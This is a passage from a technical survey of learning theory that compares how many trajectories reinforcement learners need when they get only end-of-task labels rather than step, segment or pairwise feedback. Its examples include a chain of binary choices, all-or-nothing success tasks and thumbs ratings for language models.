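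Wu and colleagues built a second version of Step-DPO that needs neither GPT-4 nor correct answers. It samples several continuations from the same state, has the comparison model judge them, and trains on the best and the worst. MPO samples the same way, so the two methods differ mainly in the loss. Step-DPO uses only which continuation won, while MPO also uses the margin. With one turn left, MPO's target for the change in a reply's log-probability is $0.4\eta$ if the reply wins 90% of its comparisons and $0.05\eta$ if it wins 55%, which is close to chance. Step-DPO would treat both replies simply as winners.

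## How many more examples does feedback on the end result require?

The bounds for SPO, MPO and OMPO are on the number of policy updates. The number of labelled trajectories also matters, because a developer has to generate conversations and pay for labels on them. To work out how many more labelled trajectories are needed when only the end is labelled, theorists hold the goal fixed. They assume that each step earns a hidden reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$ and that the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Step labels then provide more information about this total without changing the goal, whereas the summed preferences of Wu and colleagues can change it.

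Most of the results concern offline learning, in which a data policy $\mu$ has already produced $n$ trajectories and the learner cannot collect more. Step labels give a reward for every step, possibly with noise. An end label gives one number for the whole trajectory, equal on average to the total reward. The learner looks for a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's.

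### What the data must cover

Ren and Xie (2026) study a simple chain of $H$ two-way choices in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* The state is just the step number, so no choice affects what happens later. At each step, one action has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The data policy picks one of the two actions uniformly at random at every step.

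State-action coverage measures how well data from a policy $\mu$ represent another policy $\pi$ one step at a time. It is written $C_{sa}(\pi)$ and equals the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the occupancy under $\pi$ to the occupancy under $\mu$. A small value means good coverage.

The best policy in the chain always takes the better action and the data policy takes it half the time, so $C_{sa}$ is 2 for a chain of any length. Trajectory coverage, $C_{traj}$, is the same ratio for whole trajectories. The best policy always produces the same sequence of actions, which the data policy's coin tosses produce with probability $2^{-H}$, so $C_{traj}$ is $2^H$. That is 1,024 for ten steps and over a billion for thirty.

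Learning from step labels usually requires only state-action coverage, because the learner can estimate each reward separately. An end label scores the whole trajectory, so a model fitted to end labels might be accurate only for trajectories like those in the data. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved that good state-action coverage is not always enough for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories. They concluded that such feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from than step feedback. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described trajectory coverage as essential.

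Suppose a task has two steps, and the data contain only the sequences "left, left" and "right, right", in equal numbers, each with a total reward of 1. If only left is rewarded at step one and only right at step two, the best sequence is "left, right", with a total of 2. If the rewards are the other way round, the recorded totals are the same, but the best sequence is "right, left". Although each action appears half the time at each step, more totals from these two sequences would never show which case holds, whereas a single trajectory with the reward labelled at each step would.

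The example depends on data in which the second action always copies the first. A data policy that depends only on the current state can't produce such copying in the chain, because the state at step two doesn't record what happened at step one. The theorem of Zhan and colleagues allows any data distribution, including one with copying. More recent positive results assume that the data came from a single policy that depends only on the current state, so they don't contradict the theorem.

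### Turning totals into step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that under this assumption a developer can convert end labels into step labels. The developer splits the trajectories into two halves. On the first half, least squares selects the reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals $R$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2,$$

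where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate functions that includes the true one. The developer then uses $\hat r$ to label every step in the other half and runs any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

The fitted function doesn't have to match the true reward at each step. For example, adding 0.1 to all rewards at step three and subtracting 0.1 from all rewards at step four leaves every total unchanged. This shift can't be detected from the data, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

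Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores a constant factor. The bound contains $C_{sa}$ and not $C_{traj}$. Leaving out the logarithm, it takes on the order of $H^3C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories to bring this error down to $\epsilon$, in addition to whatever the step-reward algorithm needs.

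Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is at most 1. If each step can instead earn up to 1, as in the chain, the total can reach $H$, so an error of $\epsilon$ corresponds to $\epsilon/H$ on their scale. Their bound then becomes $H^5C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$. The figures below use this larger scale unless I note otherwise.

This simple conversion also needs data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. If an action is rare in the data, the fitted function may greatly overrate it, and an algorithm that maximises fitted rewards will then favour that action. A pessimistic version avoids this by fitting a separate reward model for each policy that gives the policy a low rating where the data are inconclusive. This version needs good coverage only of the best policy.

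Jia and colleagues conclude that if end labels do worse than step labels in experiments, the likely cause is the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information. Their conclusion concerns coverage and allows for extra factors of $H$. In a long task, these factors are much smaller than $2^H$, but they can still determine whether a dataset is affordable.

### Why errors at different steps don't stay hidden

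Let $f = \hat r - r^*$ be the error in the fitted reward at each step. Least squares makes these errors sum to nearly zero along a typical recorded trajectory, but individual errors can still be large if they cancel, such as +1 at step three and −1 at step seven. A new policy might reach the first error but not the second, and its total error would then be large. The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma of Jia and colleagues limits how large that total can be.

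Their argument starts with a state that the data policy visits often. Since the policy and the environment respond only to the current state, any beginning that reaches that state can be followed by any continuation from it. If some beginnings had a large positive error and others a large negative one, the same continuations couldn't cancel both, and many recorded totals would be wrong. Because the totals are accurate, the common beginnings must all have about the same error as each other, and the same holds among the common continuations.

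States where this fails are rare in the data. A new policy can visit them at most $C_{sa}$ times as often, so it spends most of its time in states where the errors can build up only a little. The proof thus accounts for the difference between the policies separately at each state. It never multiplies the ratios along a trajectory, the step that produces $2^H$ in the chain.

The original lemma has a factor of $H^3C_{sa}$. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a simpler proof that reduces it to $HC_{sa}$:

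$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} f(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_{h} f(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

For the chain, one line of algebra is enough. Write the error at step $h$ as $m_h + v_h$ for the better action and $m_h - v_h$ for the worse one, and let $M$ be the sum of the $m_h$. Because the coin tosses are independent, the average squared error of the totals in the data is $M^2 + \sum_h v_h^2$. The best policy's error is $M + \sum_h v_h$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

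$$\Big(M + \sum_h v_h\Big)^2 \le (H+1)\Big(M^2 + \sum_h v_h^2\Big).$$

For a ten-step chain, the squared error can grow by a factor of at most 11 when the learner moves from the data to the best policy. The naive bound, based on trajectory coverage, is a factor of 1,024. The factor in the original lemma is 2,000 before constants, so it is no better than the naive bound for a chain this short.

### The difficulty with text

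When the state is the full transcript, the final state and action contain the whole trajectory, so state-action coverage is no better than trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models when each token is an action. For example, if at each of ten turns a good policy always gives a reply that the data policy gives 10% of the time, both coverage numbers are $10^{10}$.

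This doesn't favour step labels, because their guarantees depend on the same $C_{sa}$. The guarantees for conversations may therefore be very weak under either kind of label. Coverage improves if a shorter state is enough. In a conversation about several unrelated questions, for example, the reward for an answer may depend only on the latest question, which makes the task much like the chain. Ren and Xie also point out that theorists can measure coverage against the candidate functions alone. If every candidate depends on a few features of a reply, the data need to cover only those features, not every possible transcript.

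### The cost in trajectories

For end labels between 0 and $H$, Ren and Xie proved that on the order of $H^4C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. Their algorithm repeatedly evaluates the current policy with pessimistic estimates that fit the totals, then shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimated values. The data only has to cover the best policy. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the growth with $H^4/\epsilon^2$, even when $C_{sa}$ is 2. They cite a 2021 theorem by Xie and colleagues that learning from step rewards can require on the order of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, and conclude that learning from end labels requires more trajectories by a factor of $H$.

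The $H^4$ lower bound comes from the chain, where a short calculation shows what determines the number of examples needed. To decide which of two actions is better at some step, the learner can compare the average labels after each. Each average uses about $n/2$ trajectories. If the labels have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

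Choosing the worse action at every step costs $H\Delta$, so gaps smaller than $\epsilon/H$ are harmless and the learner needs a standard error of about $\epsilon/H$. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{4\sigma^2H^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With this many trajectories, the expected loss is at most about $0.17\epsilon$, whatever the size of the gap. The formula therefore somewhat overestimates how many trajectories are needed, but it shows how that number grows under different kinds of label.

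Suppose each step label is 0 or 1. Its standard deviation is about 1/2, and all $H$ comparisons can use the same trajectories, so $n$ is about $H^2/\epsilon^2$. If the learner receives only the sum of these labels, the noise from all the steps makes the variance $H$ times as large, and $n$ rises to $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Ren and Xie's proof uses a label that is $H$ with probability $R/H$ and 0 otherwise, where $R$ is the trajectory's expected total. This label is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about $H/2$, so $n$ rises to $H^4/\epsilon^2$.

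The following table uses ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is an average loss of 0.05 per step.

| Label | Standard deviation | Trajectories | For $H=10$ | Labels for $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per step, 0 or 1 | $1/2$ | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ | 400 | 4,000 |
| Sum of the step labels | $\sqrt{H}/2$ | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All or nothing, 0 or $H$ | $H/2$ | $H^4/\epsilon^2$ | 40,000 | 40,000 |

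Step labels require a tenth as many trajectories as sums do, but the same number of labels. If annotators are the main expense and charge the same for any label, the two cost about the same. If running the task is expensive, as it may be for an agent that works for hours, step labels are much cheaper. Compared with all-or-nothing labels, step labels require a hundredth as many trajectories and a tenth as many labels.

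Ren and Xie attribute the extra examples that end labels require to compressing $H$ rewards into one number. In the chain, noise seems at least as important. If a judge could read the whole trajectory and score its total with an error whose standard deviation was only 1/2, 400 trajectories and 400 labels would be enough, a tenth of the labels that step feedback needs. With no noise, 11 well-chosen trajectories would give 11 equations for the 11 unknowns, which are a baseline and the effect of each choice.

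An all-or-nothing label is the noisiest label between 0 and $H$ that is right on average. Many real outcomes resemble it, such as whether a program passes its tests. With a gap of 0.05, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point. This assumes that each good choice adds a little to that chance. If success requires every step to be right, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

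The chain also shows that the increase is not always one factor of $H$. On this task, all-or-nothing labels require $H^2$ times as many examples as step labels. Ren and Xie compare the worst cases for each kind of label, and the $H^3$ bound for step rewards comes from a different task. The ratio for a particular application could be smaller or larger than $H$.

Their lower bound shows how the number of trajectories required grows with $H$, but it is of little use for small cases. It applies only when $H$ is large, and its exact form, $H^4/(1024^2\epsilon^2)$, gives less than one trajectory for the values in the table. The figure of 40,000 comes from the standard-error calculation.

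The number of trajectories needed also depends on the number of candidate reward functions. With the sharper lemma of Yuan and colleagues, fitting the rewards takes on the order of $H^3C_{sa}\log|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. Either action could be the better one at each step of the chain, so there are $2^H$ candidates, and the logarithm adds a factor of $H$. This makes the bound consistent with the $H^4/\epsilon^2$ that Ren and Xie prove necessary. Their notation omits such logarithms, so their general upper bound may exceed $H^4$ on the chain when written in full, although comparing averages shows that $H^4$ is enough there.

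### Comparisons instead of scores

Developers often have only a judge's choice between two trajectories. Jia and colleagues extend their conversion to this case by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes the judge's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee depends on $H$ and $C_{sa}$ in the same way, but the number of pairs required grows by a factor of $V^2e^{4V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 55 if totals are at most 1, but about $2 \times 10^{19}$ if they can reach 10.

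Lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the gap, which causes the exponential growth here as it does in Wang and colleagues' reduction. Wang and colleagues suspected that a finer analysis could avoid this growth, but Jia and colleagues consider it a fundamental property of the Bradley–Terry model.

Their analysis also covers DPO. If transitions are deterministic, the best policy is among the candidates, and no candidate differs too much from the reference model, DPO has a guarantee of the same form. Earlier analyses used trajectory coverage, so the new guarantee can be exponentially better in a task such as controlling a robot, where many routes lead to the same state. There is no such gain for DPO on tokens, since every route leads to a different text.

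For comparisons, Ren and Xie also obtain a leading rate of $H^4C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by constants that describe the judge. In their model, the judge prefers a trajectory whose total is $x$ points higher with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma x})$, so a larger $\gamma$ means a more decisive judge. They treat $\gamma$ and the range of totals as fixed, but the constants depend on $H$. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound on the number of pairs grows by a factor of about 44,000 for ten steps and almost a billion for twenty. Setting $\gamma = 1/H$, which makes the judge less decisive on longer tasks, removes the exponential growth but still adds a factor of about $H^2$.

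These factors are worst cases, and the chain is much easier. With gaps of 0.05, the totals of two ten-step trajectories never differ by more than half a point, so the judge's choices remain uncertain enough to be informative. A calculation like the one for scores gives about $8H^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ pairs. That is 3,200 pairs with $\gamma = 1$, where the judge picks a trajectory with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and 320,000 with $\gamma = 0.1$, where the judge picks it 52% of the time. Comparisons from a decisive judge can therefore be more useful than all-or-nothing scores, although both give only a yes or no.

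### When the learner collects its own data

In online learning, the policy generates new trajectories as it improves. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace the coverage of a fixed dataset with coverability:

$$C_{cov} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\max_{\pi,h,s,a}\;\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

$C_{cov}$ is the state-action coverage that the best possible dataset would offer for all the candidate policies at once. The learner doesn't need to have that dataset or know its contents. In the chain, the best dataset comes from choosing each action by a fair coin toss, and $C_{cov}$ is 2. If the state instead records all earlier actions, ten two-way choices lead to 1,024 different endings. Any dataset must give at least one of these endings a probability of 1/1,024 or less, and there is a policy that reaches that ending every time, so $C_{cov}$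 is 1,024.

Chen and colleagues prove that on the order of $C_{cov}\,d\,H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough when totals are at most 1, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions. When totals can reach $H$, the bound is $C_{cov}\,d\,H^5/\epsilon^2$, which is within a factor of about $H$ of the bound for GOLF, an established algorithm that sees a reward at every step. A version for Bradley–Terry comparisons has the same rate, again with constants that depend on the judge. This near-equality requires low coverability, and they also construct tasks in which learning from end labels takes exponentially more episodes under a different measure of difficulty.

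In each round, their algorithm optimistically chooses a reward function and a Q-function together, favouring pairs that predict a high total but penalising those that fit the recorded totals or the Bellman equation badly. It then runs $H$ episodes. The resulting policy controls the first step of the first episode, the first two steps of the second, and so on until it controls the whole episode. A fixed reference policy takes the remaining steps in each.

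Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first, as Jia and colleagues do offline, and then exploring with the fitted rewards can fail however many episodes the learner runs. As a simple example, suppose a learner has tried only a safe action, which has a reward of 0.5. Every guess about an untried action fits the data equally well, and least squares may happen to assign that action a reward of 0. A learner that treats this guess as a fact has no reason to try the action, so it never finds out that the reward is 1. If the learner instead chooses the rewards and the plan together optimistically, it will tend to choose a reward function in which the untried action has a high reward, and one attempt tests that guess. The offline conversion avoids this problem by assuming that the data already include the relevant actions.

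When transitions are deterministic, the learner can do without a separate reward model. The Bellman equation then holds exactly at every step, and adding it up along a trajectory gives

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})\big],$$

where $V^*(s_{H+1})$ is zero. A learner can therefore fit a Q-function directly to the totals. Chen and colleagues use this identity in a simpler online algorithm that runs one episode per round, though its bound has a factor of $H^4$ instead of $H^3$ when totals are at most 1. Yuan and colleagues use a version with a KL penalty for language models, treating the model's raw scores for the next token as Q-values. Their training loss needs only one sampled answer per prompt and one score for that answer, and the fit itself distributes the credit among the tokens.

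## When is feedback during the task indispensable?

Three conditions usually hold when end labels require more trajectories than step labels by only a factor of a power of the horizon $H$. The goal is a sum of step rewards, the data cover the individual steps well (or some obtainable dataset would), and the end label equals that sum on average. For each condition, theorists have found a task where dropping it makes end labels require exponentially more trajectories than step labels.

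### When every step has to succeed

A proof with one invalid line is not a proof, and a program with one fatal bug may fail all its tests. Ren and Xie describe such tasks with a product instead of a sum:

$$R(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h), \qquad r(s_h,a_h) \in \{0,1\}.$$

The result is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The example is again the chain of $H$ two-way choices with data from coin tosses, but now one action at each step succeeds and the other fails.

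Single steps are covered as well as before, but a trajectory succeeds only if all $H$ coin tosses come out right. On average, this happens once in $2^H$ trajectories, which is once in 1,024 for ten steps and about once in a million for twenty. A failed trajectory rules out only its own sequence of actions.

The lower bound follows from this. Suppose the learner knows that the right sequence is one of two. The data can distinguish them only if some trajectory matches one of the two exactly, and the chance that any of $n$ trajectories does so is at most $n \cdot 2^{1-H}$. Ren and Xie deduce that, for every learning method, there is a right sequence for which its success rate falls short of the best possible by an average of at least

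$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right).$$

The shortfall is therefore at least 1/8 with up to 256 trajectories when the task has ten steps, and with up to 262,144 when it has twenty. With step labels, one trajectory is enough. Each label shows whether the action at that step was right, and if it was wrong, the other action must be right.

The condition that fails is that the goal be additive, because the result here is a product. If the result were the number of right steps, correcting one mistake would always raise it by 1. With a product, correcting one mistake changes nothing unless the other $H-1$ steps are already right. In the ten-step data, the result averages 1/512 after the right action at a given step and 0 after the wrong one.

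Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient that compares two candidate reward functions, $r$ and $r'$:

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is how much the candidates disagree about single steps, and the denominator is how much of that disagreement shows in the final results. For the candidates in this chain, $\kappa$ is 1 if the goal is a sum and $H\,2^{H-1}$ if it is a product, which is 5,120 for ten steps. Ren and Xie also prove a positive result for goals other than sums, in which the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and to a second coefficient for planning. Planning can also hide differences between actions. In an all-success task, the value of an action is its reward times the chance that the remaining steps succeed, so even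 a large difference in reward between two actions hardly shows when that chance is close to zero.

If the state is redefined to record all earlier actions, as a transcript does, success becomes an ordinary reward at the last step, and the goal is again a sum of per-step rewards. But state-action coverage is then no better than trajectory coverage.

The learner could also learn from the chain without feedback during the task, usually within about a dozen trajectories, if a judge read each finished trajectory and reported how many steps were right. The learner needs information about parts of the trajectory, which an all-or-nothing verdict doesn't provide.

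### When later rewards cancel earlier ones

Chen and colleagues keep the additive goal and use only two steps. The learner first picks a direction $a$ from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space. One of them, $v$, is the hidden best direction. The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how closely the choice matches it, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a perpendicular one and −1 for the opposite. The rewards are

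$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a,v\rangle - b)\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Nothing the learner does at the second step matters, since $R_2$ depends only on the direction it has already picked. When the two rewards are added, the linear parts cancel:

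$$R_1 + R_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a,v\rangle - b).$$

Chen and colleagues space the available directions so that no two have an inner product above $b$. The ReLU term is therefore zero for every choice except $v$ itself. The following table uses $b = 2/3$.

| Match with the hidden direction, $\langle a,v\rangle$ | Step-one reward | Step-two reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
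| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the best direction) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees only totals can't tell a near miss from a bad guess, so it has to try the directions one by one, and the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of directions. This spacing allows about $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, which is 25,000 for $d = 50$ and 640 million for $d = 100$.

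Step rewards make the search unnecessary. The step-two reward falls linearly as the match improves, so each observation gives a noisy linear equation for the $d$ coordinates of $v$. Known methods for linear problems need on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. Doubling $d$ from 50 to 100 multiplies the number of episodes by four and the number of directions by about 25,000. The learner could even ignore the first reward and look for the direction with the lowest second reward.

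Chen and colleagues' guarantee for end labels requires low coverability, which is missing here. No dataset can cover every direction well, so the coverability $C_{cov}$ is at least the number of directions. Step rewards still work because their simple form lets the learner learn about directions it has never tried, but adding the rewards together destroys that form.

The number of episodes needed is exponential in $d$ only if the cancellation is exact, which is unusual. If the second step cancelled only 90% of the linear part, the total would still slope towards $v$, with a tenth of the slope of the step-two reward. Learning from a slope ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many episodes, but that increase is not exponential in $d$. The example is most useful as a warning that a proof that relies on each step's reward having a simple form may not carry over to end labels, even in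 a two-step task.

### One thumb for a long stretch of work

A judge can rate parts of a task instead of giving one label per episode or one per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give the learner one judgement for each, so $m = 1$ is end feedback and $m = H$ is step feedback. In one of their examples, people could watch a recorded drive and rate the car's driving separately at an intersection, while reversing and while parking.

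Each step earns a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the goal is the highest expected total. In one version, the judge gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the rewards in a segment add up to $x$, the probability of a thumbs up is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The probability of a thumbs up depends on a segment's total through the same sigmoid curve that the Bradley–Terry model applies to a difference in scores. The curve is almost flat at its ends, so labels there give little information, as do lopsided comparisons. For example, totals of 9 and 10 get a thumbs up 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. A longer segment can have a larger total, which may fall on the flat part of the curve.

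Du and colleagues proved that their algorithm's regret (here the total reward lost while learning) contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

The slope of the sigmoid is about $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is large, and the error of an estimate grows with one over the square root of the slope, which gives $e^{x/2}$. The largest possible total for a segment is $x = Hr_{\max}/m$. Since the average loss per episode shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, reaching a given accuracy takes more episodes by the square of the factor. For $H = 10$ and $r_{\max} = 1$:

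| Judgements per episode, $m$ | Steps per judgement | Factor in the regret | Factor in the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 148 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra judgements. Going from one judgement to two reduces the regret factor by 136, while going from five to ten reduces it by about 1.

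Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor very close to this one. Their lower bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{m}$, because a short segment shows only a small part of the difference between two policies, while each judgement is still noisy. Multiplying by $\sqrt{m}$ gives factors of 148, 17, 6.1 and 5.2, so more judgements still help, but the last few help even less.

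These numbers depend on the reward scale. If the total reward for the task can't exceed 1, $r_{\max}$ is 0.1 and the factor is only 1.6 with a single judgement at the end. The factor becomes exponential when the judge is certain enough to approve every good episode.

The hard task behind the lower bound has this property. Only the first action matters. The right one leads to a state that pays $r_{\max}$ at every later step, and the others lead to a state that pays slightly less. With ten steps, the learner may have to distinguish totals of 10 and 9.9, and the judge approves of both 99.995% of the time. Estimating the difference in approval rates with a standard error as large as the difference would take about 4 million episodes per action. If the judge instead compared two finished episodes under the Bradley–Terry model, the better one would win 52.5% of the time, and 400 comparisons would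 give the same relative precision. The difficulty therefore comes from the label not equaling the total on average, and asking a different question at the end can sometimes fix this as well as asking more often can.

The flat ends are a problem only because the goal is to maximise the total reward. A developer who instead wanted the highest chance of a thumbs up would lose almost nothing by treating totals of 9 and 10 as equal. Earlier work on thumbs for whole episodes maximised that chance, which can favour a different policy from maximising the average total. Suppose one policy always gets a total of 3, while another gets 10 or −2 with equal probability. The second has the higher average total, 4, but it gets a thumbs up only 56% of the time, compared with 95% for the first.

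Du and colleagues tested the theory in a small simulated task with nine states, five actions, 100 steps per episode and $r_{\max} = 0.5$. Over 30,000 episodes, the regret rose steeply as the number of judgements per episode fell from 20 to 1. The theoretical factor rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion over the same range.

### Large state spaces and the choice of cut points

The guarantees of Du and colleagues grow with the number of states and actions, so they are of little use for text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, describe each state and action by $d$ known features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The bounds then depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. For thumbs, they prove that any algorithm must have a regret on the order of

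$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\,\sqrt{Km}$$

on some task after enough episodes $K$, and their own algorithm has the same exponential factor. When the learner also has to discover the transition probabilities, the regret has extra terms, but the exponential factor is the same.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether choosing the cut points carefully would help. Their algorithm uses the finished episode to decide how many segments to make and where to cut, then collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each segment. Its regret bound contains the square root of a sum over the segments, in which a segment of length $\ell$ adds $1/\mu'(\ell\, r_{\max})$, one over the slope of the sigmoid at the segment's largest possible total reward. With $r_{\max} = 1$, two segments of five steps add up to about 300, while a segment of eight and a segment of two add up to about 3,000, which makes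 this part of the bound about three times as large after taking the square root. For a given number of segments, equal lengths give the best bound, and the features of the visited states affect it only through logarithms.

This result comes from comparing upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that equal segments are best in every task. The model also assumes that the judge is equally reliable wherever a segment ends. A person may judge a finished subtask more accurately than five arbitrary turns of a conversation, which would be a reason to end segments at natural breaks.

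### Why more numerical scores can hardly help

The result is different if the judge reports a number. Du and colleagues assume that the reward at every step has an independent random error and that the judge reports the sum over each segment. Their algorithm has a regret on the order of $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$ in the worst case. Apart from logarithms, neither expression contains $m$. In an experiment with three states, 100 steps and 1,000 episodes, the regret hardly changed for small $m$ and decreased slightly for large $m$.

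Splitting an episode into more segments gives the learner more reports, but each report covers fewer steps. The $m$ reports from an episode add up to the same total, with the same error, as a single report at the end. Splitting therefore doesn't help a learner who only needs to know how good whole episodes are.

This seems to conflict with Ren and Xie's conclusion that end labels require $H$ times as many trajectories as step labels, but the two results differ in two assumptions. First, the error in Du and colleagues' total has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{H}$, whereas Ren and Xie's lower bound uses the all-or-nothing label, whose standard deviation is proportional to $H$. Second, Du and colleagues hold the number of states and actions fixed as $H$ grows, and an action's average reward in a given state is the same at every step, while each extra step in Ren and Xie's additive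 chain adds a new unknown.

The calculation in the next table separates the two effects. It assumes ten steps and an acceptable total loss of 0.5, and uses the standard-error estimate that gave 40,000 trajectories for all-or-nothing labels on the chain. "Separate choices" refers to that chain, and "one repeated choice" refers to a task where the same two actions, with the same average rewards, are available at every step and the learner tries each for whole episodes. A summed score has an error from every step, while an all-or-nothing score for a segment is either 0 or the segment's length.

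| Task | Error in the score | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | Summed | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Separate choices | All or nothing | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| One repeated choice | Summed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One repeated choice | All or nothing | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40 |

Only in the third row, which has both features of Du and colleagues' setting, is the number of trajectories the same across the columns. Splitting the episode reduces that number by a factor of $m$ if either the label noise or the number of unknowns changes, and by a factor of $m^2$ if both change. Ren and Xie's lower bound belongs to the first column of the second row.

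For summed scores, however, Liu and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret is on the order of $d\sqrt{HK}$, which doesn't depend on $m$ even if the number of features $d$ grows with the task. This bound describes the hardest task for each $m$. When every action's reward depends on all $d$ unknowns at once, a score for a single step doesn't isolate any of them. In the chain, it isolates exactly one, so the chain is easier than the worst case when step scores are available. Whether an application gains from more frequent scores therefore depends on whether its steps involve different unknowns. They probably do in a software task with a database, a web page and a payment system, but they may not in a long conversation about one user's writing style.

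### What changes for a pretrained model

The all-success bound assumes data from coin tosses, but a pretrained language model starts with much better guesses. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and training can make these fully successful trajectories more likely. The effect of a single step is also easier to detect, because the chance of overall success is 39% after a right action at that step and 0 after a wrong one, compared with 1/512 and 0 under coin tosses.

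The number of attempts per success still grows exponentially, only more slowly:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a million | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 90% | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 194 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.1 | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 2.7 |

For the software-repair agents that averaged about 64 turns, a 90% success rate per turn would mean about one success in 850 attempts, and 99% would mean about one in two. The real figures should be better than these, since an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. An average success rate can also obscure one very hard step. If nine steps each succeed 90% of the time and the tenth only once in a thousand attempts, the whole task succeeds about once in 2,600. The model would then learn very slowly from end labels, and a judge who looked only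 at the hard step would be far more useful than one who looked at all ten.

A good starting point also helps in Chen and colleagues' two-step problem. A model that already picks the best direction 1% of the time would try it about 50 times in 5,000 episodes, whether there are thousands of other directions or millions.

Thumbs ratings can be less informative when the model starts out good, because most of its conversations already score on the flat part of the sigmoid. Suppose a right step earns 1, a wrong step earns −1, and training has raised the success rate per step from 90% to 95%. With one thumbs rating per ten-step conversation, approval rises only from 99.6% to 99.9%, while the share of conversations in which every step succeeds rises from 35% to 60%.

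The following figures are the number of conversations needed with each version of the model to measure the improvement with a standard error half the size of the improvement.

| Label | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| One thumb for the whole conversation | 1,750 |
| One thumb for each step | 320 |
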